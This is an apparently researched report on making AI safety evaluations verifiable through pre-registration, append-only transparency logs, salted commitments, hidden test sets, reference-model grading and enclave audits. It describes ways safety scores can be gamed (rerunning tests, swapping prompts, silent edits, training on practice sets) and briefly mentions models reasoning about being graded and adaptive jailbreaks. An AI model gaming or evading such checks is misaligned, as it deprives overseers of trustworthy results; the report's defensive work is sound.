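An AI developer that changes its test plan can usually still get the result under the original plan, by running the registered version of the test again or re-grading the saved answers with the registered rubric. Clinical investigators don't always have that option, since they can't go back and measure a patient's blood pressure on a date they missed. A developer therefore rarely has a good excuse for leaving the original plan's result out of its report.

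Some developers fix parts of their scoring in advance without using a registry. OpenAI, for example, published its length penalty for HealthBench four months before applying it to GPT-6 Sol. Few published safety scores have even this protection. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

### PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval is a step-by-step protocol for planning, registering and reporting an AI evaluation. Carro and colleagues modeled it on CRISP-DM, a widely used standard for data-mining projects, and added the practice of registration from the experimental sciences.

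| Phase | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose of the evaluation, the system and version under test, and the criteria for success |
| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses the tests, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Writes the plan and registers it |
| 4. Data collection | Sets up and pilots the test, runs it and cleans the data |
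| 5. Data analysis | Carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Reports the results, explains any deviations and completes the registration |

At the end of phase 3, the evaluator submits everything decided so far to a repository that timestamps it. The entry can be public, or the evaluator can share it only with a review board or another trusted party. At the end of phase 6, the evaluator files the final report beside the plan so readers can compare them.

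Carro and colleagues' protocol schedules some decisions too late to prevent quiet changes. Evaluators draft the rubrics for human or automated graders in phase 4, after registration. In phase 5, when they have begun to explore the data, they may define which cases to exclude. Carro and colleagues do ask evaluators to document changes, and evaluators can settle both matters earlier if they want to. But someone could follow the protocol faithfully and still choose the exclusions after seeing which cases the model failed.

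The protocol also gives little guidance on how good a result must be before a developer releases the model, because that depends on the use. Carro and colleagues consider the protocol poorly suited to very short timelines and to routine evaluations with standard methods, but most useful when the results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision. System cards fit both descriptions. Most of their tests are routine, and developers often run them shortly before a release, but the results also serve as this kind of evidence. Large developers would have to adapt the protocol, since it is mainly meant for small and medium-sized teams.

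The protocol's effect on AI evaluations is still unknown. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, but five apply it to studies that other people had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical.

Evaluation Cards, the reporting scheme from Reuel and colleagues, sorts what an evaluator should report into five groups: design, preparation before the run, execution, later maintenance, and publication. The design group includes pre-registration, and the preparation group includes scoring rules, pilot runs and held-out test data. However, the working software collects only what is likely to appear in published documents. It leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems that a card can link to.

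A link would make the card much more informative, because a complete report written afterward can still describe a test the developer chose for its result. Current reports are not even complete. Where a developer and an outside party both reported the same kind of result, outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers gave none.

### A registered safety study that had to change

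Gringras ran one of the few large safety studies with a registered plan. The study tested whether safety scores hold up when a model works inside a scaffold, software that organizes the model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of it. The main study compared six models, each used directly and in three scaffolds, and produced 60,112 scored results.

Gringras had registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but then realized that the questions didn't measure a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum to the registration, kept the original questions as a control, and reported their results separately. Without the registration, a reader couldn't tell whether the researcher had changed the test because it was faulty or because the results were inconvenient.

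In a later experiment, Gringras presented the same items as open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, and measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points on some of the tests. Gringras had fixed the design before collecting the data, but labels the experiment exploratory throughout the paper because the idea for it came from the main results.

The study also shows how much the grading method can matter. For five exploratory findings, Gringras compared the verdicts of an AI grader with those of a simple program that looks for refusal wording. Using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five. A plan that included only the words "we will measure refusals" would have permitted either method.

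Gringras had registered a two-point margin for the scaffolds, within which a difference would count as negligible. Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, inside the margin, and the third lowered it by 7.3. If Gringras had chosen the margin after seeing these results, readers could reasonably have wondered whether the results had influenced the choice.

### What a registered safety evaluation should fix

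A registered plan for a safety test has to cover every part of the measurement that could change the score and be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer followed it. The examples below on the right are invented.

| Part of the plan | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | "Conversations about self-harm" | All 1,000 conversations in version 3 of a named file |
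| Conditions | "Standard settings" | The exact system prompt, sampling settings and tools, with product safeguards off |
| Rubric | "Our current policy" | The full text of the rubric, with its date |
| Grader | "An AI grader" | The grader model's snapshot and prompt, and its measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
| Model | "The new model" | The snapshots of the new model and of the older one it will be compared with |
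| Attempts | "Repeated sampling" | One answer per case, with no repeat runs except after a server error |
| Exclusions | "Invalid cases removed" | No exclusions, and a case that still has no answer after three tries counts as a failure |
| Threshold | "No meaningful regression" | The upper 95% confidence limit on the increase in failures is below 3 points |

The developer may not know which snapshot will be final when it writes the plan. It can register the rule for choosing one, then add the snapshot's identifier before testing starts. If it intends to test ten snapshots and release the best, it should state this in the plan and reserve fresh test cases for the one it picks.

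The plan should also name the main result. A card with 30 safety scores will usually contain some improvements and some declines by chance alone, and a developer that hasn't said in advance which scores matter most can emphasize the improvements in its summary. Secondary results still belong in the card, as they do in a trial report.

Writing down a threshold forces the developer to check whether the test is large enough to support it. Suppose the old and new models are equally safe, and each fails about 10% of 1,000 cases. If the two runs are treated as independent, the new model would have about a 72% chance of passing the three-point rule in the table. With a one-point limit, that chance would fall to 18%. It is much better to learn this before the run, because any proposal to loosen the rule after a failure will look like an excuse.

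A test can still be bad even if its plan is fixed in advance, but critics can object to it before the results arrive, when nobody can accuse them of objecting because they dislike the results.

### Secrecy, exploration and speed

Some safety tests can't be public. A detailed plan for measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might help that person, and a published list of jailbreak prompts would soon end up in training data. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the subtler worry that, for research in general, visible gaps in a registry could point a novice toward hazardous work, and that not publishing a registered study may itself reveal something. The post concludes that the drawbacks of such a database probably outweigh its benefits, partly because it would need wide cooperation to work.

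Developers can avoid most of this by sealing the sensitive parts of the plan. They can publish the number of cases and attempts, the counting rule and the threshold, and either deposit the prompts and rubric with a trusted party or publish only a cryptographic hash of them. The existence of such a test is seldom secret, since system cards already discuss tests for biological and cyber risks. A sealed plan protects readers only if somebody eventually opens it and compares it with the report. Otherwise, a developer could seal a vague plan and get the same credit as for a precise one.

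People who probe a model for weaknesses often find the most important failures by following something odd, and no plan could have listed these in advance. Carro and colleagues argue that registration still allows this kind of exploration; it only separates what the evaluator planned from what they found along the way. This distinction should matter most when an unplanned analysis makes the model look safer, because that result needs confirming on fresh cases. A developer that finds a dangerous behavior should report and act on it, even if it wasn't looking for it.

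Developers release models too often to write a long new protocol for each one. Google DeepMind, for example, published cards for three Flash models in six weeks. But most tests carry over from one model to the next, so a developer could register one standing plan per test and add a few lines for each release, naming the model and anything that has changed. Planning may also save time. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. Carro and colleagues' own protocol requires more documentation than usual, but they expect fewer badly designed tests to offset some of the extra work.

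Developers need a way to amend plans that turn out to be wrong. An amendment made before the first run needs only a date and a reason. Suppose instead that the first run is over and the model has failed 6% of cases under the registered rubric, where the limit is 5%. The developer reads the failures and finds that the rubric wrongly penalizes answers that give the number of a crisis line. After it corrects the rubric and re-grades all the answers, the failure rate falls to 4%. The correction may be right, but it has turned a failed test into a passed one. The card should therefore show both figures, as with corrections under a monotone rule, and an outsider should decide which one to compare with the limit.

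## Append-only records: lessons from software transparency logs

A registered plan is useful only if readers can later find the original versions of both the plan and the results. Developers publish system cards as web pages and PDF files, and edit them after release, usually for good reasons. Readers can learn from a change log that something changed, but often not what was there before.

### Cards that change after release

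OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores in the Astra card on September 22, 2026, but left the original scores out of the card's change log. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, offers a clue to what they were. It gives Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, while the corrected card gives 64.7%, and both put GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5%. If the first version of the card had the launch post's figure, the correction raised Astra's lead from 2.9 points to 4.2. This is a guess, because the two documents may have used different settings. OpenAI could have given the original score in one line of the change log.

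Another entry, dated September 9, records that OpenAI removed a plot comparing metrics from the section on how often Astra reasons about being graded, "to reduce confusion". Readers of the current card can't judge whether the plot was confusing, though it may well have been.

Anthropic replaced a chart in the Claude Opus 4.5 card in November 2025. The original showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. The new one shows scores on a semi-private set, as reported by the foundation behind the test. Anthropic also corrected its statement that it had trained only on the public training puzzles, because its training material had drawn on the public test puzzles too. Anthropic explained this important correction openly. But while the change log gives the old and new text for typing errors, such as "of of" becoming "of", readers can't see the old chart, so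 they can't tell how the model scored on the puzzles it may have been trained on.

Launch posts can change even faster. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies of the Astra post that the Internet Archive saved on launch day. OpenAI had published the post, withdrawn it, and republished it with different numbers. The last column below comes from a later version.

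| Figure in the launch post | First version | Republished version | Next day | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Recent ExploitBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

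For a few hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate was 4.7 times Astra's instead of 2.9 times. All five figures have since returned to their starting values, so anyone who compared only the first and latest versions would find no difference.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most results vary by a few percentage points between runs. Not all the edits favored Astra, since the higher ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol reduced Astra's lead. Still, the public knows about these changes only because an outside library happened to be saving copies.

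In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted such edits in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will test for catastrophic risks. Nobody has done the same for system cards. Across eight revisions for which the developer had published some account of the changes, those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of change is enough. Developers left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

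AI models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, and no human independent of Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The file histories are easier to verify. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file under the same web address or version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic's compliance framework has a detailed change log covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the log against them.

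The developer writes and stores the change log, and can also edit it. Readers need a record in which old entries cannot disappear unnoticed. Browser makers and website operators have used this kind of record for years.

### Certificate Transparency

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority. Browsers trust a list of these authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. An attacker who has such a certificate and can intercept a connection can pose as the real site. The site's owner may never find out, because only the victims see the certificate.

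Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) credits the DigiNotar break-in with prompting Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates as authorities issue them. The logs let a site's owner find a bad certificate, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

The current specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, provided there is a rule about what the log accepts.

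### Checking a log with a few hashes

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256 function. Changing a single digit in the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

A log could publish one hash of its entire contents after each addition, but readers would then have to download everything to check it. Certificate Transparency instead arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains:

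entry hash = HASH(0x00 || entry)

pair hash = HASH(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The symbol || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The different prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Laurie and colleagues work through a tree with seven entries:

| Hash | Computed from |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f and j | Entries 1 to 7, in that order |
| g | a and b |
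| h | c and d |
| i | e and f |
| k | g and h |
| l | i and j |
| Root | k and l |

The log operator regularly signs a statement, called the *signed tree head*, that gives the number of entries, the time and the root. Because of the signature, the operator can't later deny having published that root.

An *inclusion proof* lets a reader confirm that the log contains a particular entry. For entry 4, the log supplies c, g and l. The reader hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d into h, then g and h into k, then k and l into a root. If that root matches the signed one, entry 4 is in the log.

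A *consistency proof* lets a reader confirm that the log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved the signed tree head when the log had four entries and its root hash was k. The log now has seven entries and supplies one extra hash, l. If hashing k and l together gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

If entry 2 is a safety score and the developer changes it from 82% to 88%, that changes b, and therefore g, k and the root. The reader still has the old k, so to pass the check, the developer would need a value of l that produces the new root from the old k, and finding one should be infeasible.

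The proof is this short because four entries fill a complete branch of the tree. If a reader saved the six-entry root instead, the log has to supply i, j and k. Proofs grow much more slowly than the log. With 10,000 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal to log AI agents' actions in this way, cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

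### Split views

A dishonest log operator can get around these proofs by keeping two logs and showing them to different readers, which is called a *split view*. For example, one reader sees a history in which entry 2 is 82%, and another sees one in which it is 88%. Each history is internally consistent, so both readers' checks succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party, since remedies were still in development.

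If the two readers compared their signed tree heads, they would find different roots for the same number of entries. Because the operator signed both, the readers would also have evidence to show everyone else. But readers who don't know each other have no occasion to compare them.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) adopts a solution from Syta and colleagues, in which independent *witnesses* co-sign each tree head. A witness keeps the last tree head it signed and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, an operator would need six signatures to maintain two histories, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do.

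Witnesses for a log of safety scores would only store one tree head and check a few hashes, so they wouldn't need to understand safety testing or see any secret prompts. A university, a government institute or a rival developer could do this at almost no cost.

Witnesses confirm only that everyone sees the same history, so someone else has to read the entries. In Certificate Transparency, *monitors* download new entries and alert website owners to certificates they didn't request.

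### Why authorities log their certificates

Certificate authorities had no reason to welcome this scrutiny, but they log the certificates they sell because, according to Cloudflare, many modern browsers reject a certificate without signed timestamps from at least two logs. A log issues a timestamp as evidence of submission when it accepts a certificate.

AI developers face no equivalent of a browser's refusal to accept unlogged certificates, because a model with unlogged safety scores runs as well as any other. A government could require logging, and customers, journalists and leaderboard operators could create some pressure by declining to repeat scores that have no log entry. That pressure would be much weaker than a browser's refusal, which is automatic and immediate.

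### Twelve certificates that went unnoticed

In September 2025, Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Millions of devices use Cloudflare's public service at that address to look up website names. An attacker who intercepted a connection and had one of the certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina.

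Fina had submitted all twelve certificates to the public logs. The first dated from February 2024, so the evidence had been available for more than 18 months before a post appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site, on September 1, 2025. By then, Fina had revoked nine, some within minutes, but the other three were still in force.

Cloudflare was better placed to notice than almost anyone, because it runs some of the logs and offers its customers a monitoring service. But its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't filtered the alerts well enough for its staff to keep up with them, and there were so many that it hadn't turned them on for all of its own domains. Its staff misjudged the first two reports that outsiders sent them, and acted only after a third appeared on a public mailing list.

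Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Any damage would also have been limited, since Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina by default but those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not.

The log worked well once someone read it. A public *Incident Report* listed serial numbers, linked to the entries and cited the rules that Fina had apparently broken, so anyone could check the accusation. But enforcement is incomplete, because most programs that look up website names, unlike browsers, don't require logging. Cloudflare regards the detection as lucky.

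It would be harder to find people to read a log of safety scores than a log of certificates. A company has an obvious reason to look for false certificates for its own web address, whereas a revised safety score harms no one in particular. Rival developers have some motive to look, especially when a card includes scores for their models. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard that the nonprofit uses to track changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Watchtower is the closest existing counterpart to a certificate monitor, but it covers documents written for people.

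Cloudflare's trouble with noisy alerts suggests that log entries should be easy for software to filter. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard for AI companies includes whether a change log is machine-readable and whether the company notifies developers of changes. A monitor for safety scores could ignore routine entries and send an alert when a correction improves a result, a run has no outcome, or the share of graded cases drops sharply.

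### What each entry should contain

This is one possible design, using the same mechanism as Certificate Transparency:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact snapshot, preferably with a hash of its weights |
| Instrument version | Version numbers for the test cases, conditions, rubric, grader and counting rule |
| Plan | A hash of the registered plan |
| Test set | A hash of the test cases |
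| Results | Passes, failures and totals for every outcome in the plan |
| Graded fraction | The share of cases that reached the grader |
| Correction | The number of any earlier entry that this one corrects, with the reason |

The results should include counts as well as percentages. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the Astra card doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

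A log of instrument versions would also explain some discrepancies between published figures. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the forbidden-shortcut test is 55.4% in the Astra card, 59.6% in the card's later appendix and 48.2% in the launch post. Readers could check the log to see whether the test, the settings or the counting rule had changed.

The correction field replaces editing. The previous section ended with a model that failed 6% of cases until the developer corrected a faulty rubric and re-graded the answers. In the log, that would look like this:

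| Entry | Event | Rubric | Failures | Graded | Corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Run 1 registered | 3.0 | | | |
| 42 | Run 1 finished | 3.0 | 60 of 1,000 | 100% | |
| 43 | Run 1 re-graded | 3.1 | 40 of 1,000 | 100% | 42 |

The developer can still report only the 4% figure in its system card. But entry 42 remains in the log, and a monitor that looks for corrections in the developer's favor will find it straight away.

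A log of hashes lets anyone check whether a copy of an old card is genuine, but it can't restore a version the developer has deleted. Zhu had to get 14 of the 52 documents in the study from the Internet Archive, and couldn't find three known versions at all. Somebody other than the developer should therefore keep copies of the public documents, and a trusted custodian should keep copies of the secret ones.

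### Sealing secret tests

A developer can seal a secret test or plan by publishing a hash of it in the log and revealing the contents later. This is called a *commitment*. The hash alone is enough to hide a long, unpredictable file, but it does not protect contents that are short or guessable. Suppose the file contains only the failure rate that a model must not exceed, to a tenth of a percent. There are 1,001 possible values from 0 to 100, and anyone could hash them all to find the match.

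The developer can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a long random string that it keeps secret:

commitment = HASH(salt || file)

With 32 random bytes of salt, there are far too many combinations to try. To open the commitment, the developer publishes the file and the salt or gives them to an auditor. Anyone who has both can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the log. If the hashes match, the file is the one the developer sealed.

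Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, built a prototype to keep an AI judge from adjusting its score once it knows which model wrote the answer. The judge picks a score and a salt and submits only a hash of the two. Without the salt, anyone could guess the score, since there are so few possible values. The model then reveals its identity, the judge submits the score and salt, and a program checks them against the hash. The prototype ran on Anvil, which simulates an Ethereum blockchain on a single machine, so it had no independent witnesses.

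*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, already uses a published hash to commit its makers to 1,200 hidden questions. They also published hashes of the software packages, which fix the wording of the questions and the grader. The software generates the questions from a secret 32-byte key, so if the questions leak, the makers can use a new key to generate a new set of the same kind. Developers can ask the makers to score a model on the hidden questions. The hashes are in both the paper and the project's code repository, so to change them unnoticed, someone would have to change both, along with every copy that readers have saved.

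A developer can also reveal part of a sealed test. Before the test, the developer gives each case its own salt, arranges the commitments in a Merkle tree and logs the root. Afterward, an auditor picks 50 of the 1,000 transcripts at random, and the developer has to prove that each prompt was in the sealed set, while the other 950 prompts stay secret. If the developer had swapped in 50 easier prompts after sealing, the auditor would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one of them.

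A developer could cheat by sealing ten different plans and opening only the one that suits its results, though all ten commitments would be visible in the log. Each commitment should have a date by which the developer must open it, at least to an auditor. Readers should treat any commitment still unopened after that date as a failed test, even if the developer claims to have lost the salt.

### Logs for AI systems so far

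No AI developer appears to run a public log of this kind for its safety scores. Researchers have built or proposed related logs, mostly to record what an AI system did.

NovaFabric, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili presented in September 2026, saves an AI agent's calls to models and tools in a file called a capsule, signs and timestamps the capsule, and adds it to an append-only Merkle log. It can also attest that someone has removed a password or other secret from the record. It detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested.

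On average, the capsules contained only 65% of the kinds of evidence expected across ten test scenarios, because NovaFabric doesn't yet capture some events. It is also designed to drop records under heavy load rather than slow down the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports the share captured, which serves the same purpose as the graded fraction in a safety test. The system is experimental, and no independent party has yet tried to verify one of its exported records.

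The closest proposal to a log of safety scores concerns research funding. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log in the style of Certificate Transparency for the grades that an AI model gives to grant applications. An applicant could check that the agency had used the approved model, rubric and prompt, and that nobody had changed the grade afterward. If the AI were grading a model's answers instead of applications, these checks would cover most of what a reader of a system card would want to know about the grader. The design relies on attested hardware to establish what ran.

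A log can also have the right cryptography but no readers. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which records the decisions an AI system makes under its policies. The paper calls it a local evidence mechanism because it has no public service, no witnesses and no way for readers to compare what they have seen. A developer that hashed its safety scores on its own servers would also have a local evidence mechanism.

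### False entries and missing runs

Nobody can tell from a log whether an entry is true. A developer can hash an invented table of results as easily as a real one. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the contrary belief among common misconceptions about blockchains, and points out that a permanent record of a model, an input and an output doesn't prove that the model produced the output. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges a similar limit in NovaFabric, where someone who holds a signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. A log does make lying riskier, because the developer can't withdraw a false entry if a former employee or a repeat test later contradicts it.

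A missing entry is a harder problem, and the comparison with certificates does not hold for it. An attacker has to show a false certificate to a browser to use it, and the browser can then require proof that the certificate was logged. A developer, however, can benefit from a bad test result without showing it to anyone, by running the test again.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of cases, and the developer has promised a measured rate of no more than 4% on a test with 1,000 cases. One run has about an 8% chance of meeting that limit by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times on fresh cases, it has a 57% chance of meeting the limit at least once. It could then log only a passing run, and the entry would still be accurate and every hash valid.

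The most useful remedy is to log each run before it starts. The developer enters the model, the plan and a run number, and later adds the outcome. If the developer reports run 7 in the system card, readers can look up the six before it. A run without an outcome by its deadline counts as a failure, so abandoning a run that is going badly doesn't help. If a run crashes, the developer logs the reason and the number of cases completed.

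Numbering doesn't help if the developer runs the test first and registers it afterward. Choosing the test cases at random after registration can partly prevent this. Once the developer registers a run, an outside service publishes a random number, which the developer must use to select cases from a large pool. The developer can't know the selection in advance, so it can't register a run it has already finished. It could still run the whole pool in private and learn roughly what score to expect, but it couldn't choose a selection that happened to score well.

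Outside companies sometimes have records that would reveal an unlogged run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a design called Notarized Agents, in which services sign receipts for the calls they receive from an AI agent and publish them, encrypted, in a log with witnesses. If a developer used another company's model as its grader, that company could issue similar receipts for each batch of answers. An auditor who found receipts for 10,000 graded answers but log entries for only 1,000 would have reason to ask about the other 9,000. There would be no such receipts if the developer graded its tests with its own model.

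Developers also run safety tests many times during training to see whether a change has helped. Logging every run in full would bury the entries that matter, as happened with Cloudflare's alerts. But exempting these runs would let a developer practice on the same cases until it was sure of passing. A reasonable compromise is to log only a running count of practice runs and to reserve a set of cases that the developer never uses for practice.

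The developer could still break that rule in secret, so it should have to say whether it has. Reuel and colleagues, in their reporting scheme, ask evaluators whether they ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and how they dealt with the risk of selective reporting. A developer could lie, but it would then have made a false statement in a record it can't edit, instead of just leaving something out.

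## Outside control of tests, reference points and corrections

A developer that logs every run still chooses the test, runs it and decides when a result needs correcting. An outsider can instead keep the test cases, supervise the run, set the reference point for judging the score, or decide whether to approve changes. Each arrangement blocks a different kind of manipulation, so a developer that hands over only one of these jobs can still manipulate the result in other ways.

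### Hidden test cases

AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which sends chatbots single prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to financial advice without a disclaimer.

MLCommons bought the prompts from outside suppliers and drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers can practice on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the other set secret, bases the official grades on it, and doesn't let developers run it on demand. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

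A developer can't drop awkward cases from a hidden set of prompts. The hidden and practice prompts come from the same pool, so a model that breaks the rules 2% of the time should do so at nearly the same rate on each set, usually within about 0.35 percentage points. If it breaks them on 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the hidden ones, the developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts.

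The weak point is that MLCommons has to send the hidden prompts to the developer's own servers to test a model through its API, and the developer could save them. Ghosh and colleagues include this risk in a long registry of ways the benchmark could fail. The reserve prompts could also help reveal a leak, since a model trained on leaked prompts would do better on old prompts than on new ones, but MLCommons would find out only afterward.

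MLCommons also keeps its grader secret. This seems to conflict with the advice to name the grader in a test plan, but it prevents developers from installing the grader as a filter and blocking every answer it flags. If a developer did this with the earlier grader, which caught 45 of 50 violations in 1,000 answers, the product would get a perfect score with five violations still in it. MLCommons could still help readers by publishing the grader's error rates without the grader.

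Hidden prompts are still fixed, so they can miss unsafe answers that an attacker who adapts would get. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. AILuminate does not test against expert attackers, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that such attackers would get substantially more unsafe answers than readers would expect from its grades.

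### Grades relative to a reference model

AILuminate bases most of its grades on a comparison:

relative ratio = model's violation rate / reference system's violation rate

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

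To build the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same models years later, whereas a developer can withdraw a model that it offers only through an API.

A ratio also protects against some changes of test, as this invented example shows. The model under test is the same in every row.

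| Situation | Model's violations | Reference's violations | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.2 | Good |
| Harder prompts | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.2 | Good |
| First prompts, safer reference | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.4 | Fair |
| First prompts, still safer reference | 2.4% | 0.8% | 3.0 | Poor |

Harder prompts don't change the grade if they affect the tested model and the reference in proportion, but a new reference can move the model by two grades. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and intend this to raise the standard. A rising standard suits a buyer choosing among today's products, but a reader who sees a model drop from Good to Fair can't tell from the grade whether the model got worse or its competitors got better.

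The published grades for version 1.0 were sensitive to this. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, of which four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Only one of the small open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B, was Very Good, meaning it had at most half the reference's violations. If another company had released a small open model as safe as Gemma, the reference's violation rate would have fallen by at least half. Every system's ratio to the reference would have at least doubled, and any Good system with a ratio above 0.75 would have dropped to Fair or below.

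On a fixed set of prompts, adding models to the pool can only make the reference safer, so a developer can't improve its own grade by releasing an unsafe small model. It could lower a rival's grade by releasing very safe ones. The reference is the second-best score in the pool, so the developer would need to release two such models to make the reference safer than the best existing score.

Grading errors cause a subtler problem. The AILuminate grader is designed to miss few violations, at the price of many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference suffers from the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. But false alarms also pull every ratio toward 1. Suppose the grader catches all violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers:

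| System | True violations | Observed violations | True grade | Observed grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | 3.96% | | |
| Safer model | 0.5% | 2.49% | Very Good | Good |
| Less safe model | 4.0% | 5.92% | Fair | Good |

The less safe model has eight times as many violations as the safer one, and both get the same grade.

MLCommons requires companies that publicize a grade to give the version number, and to label grades from a retired version "obsolete" and unfit for safety decisions. Companies may not keep advertising a product's old grade after changing its weights, system prompt or safety features. MLCommons can respond to violations with a public correction or a permanent ban.

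These rules prevent a developer from quoting results from an old, easy version of the test. But they also restrict new results on retired versions to internal work and to scientific publications that also report results on the latest version. A developer would apparently break the rules by including a full overlap run, with the new model's score on the old test, in its launch announcement. An exception for old-version results published beside current ones would solve this.

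### Runs on protected hardware

An outsider that sends its prompts to an API has to trust that the model answering is the one on sale. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of exactly which software started inside. The audit works as follows:

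1. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and issues a signed statement that the key belongs to that software.
2. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test cases and the grading code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one aggregate result.
4. It signs a record that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test cases and the code, and publishes the record in a transparency log.
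5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights have the same hash before it answers.

The auditor never sees the model's weights and keeps the test hidden from the developer. The fifth step would give customers a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one that was evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall found no such way at any of the nine companies they examined.

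The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a CPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary CPU with the same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

In their introduction, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of inference in the enclave at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure matches the table, but the second is the cost of an ordinary CPU relative to a GPU. At the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the factor of 2.2 comes from having to rent a machine twice as large, since the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%.

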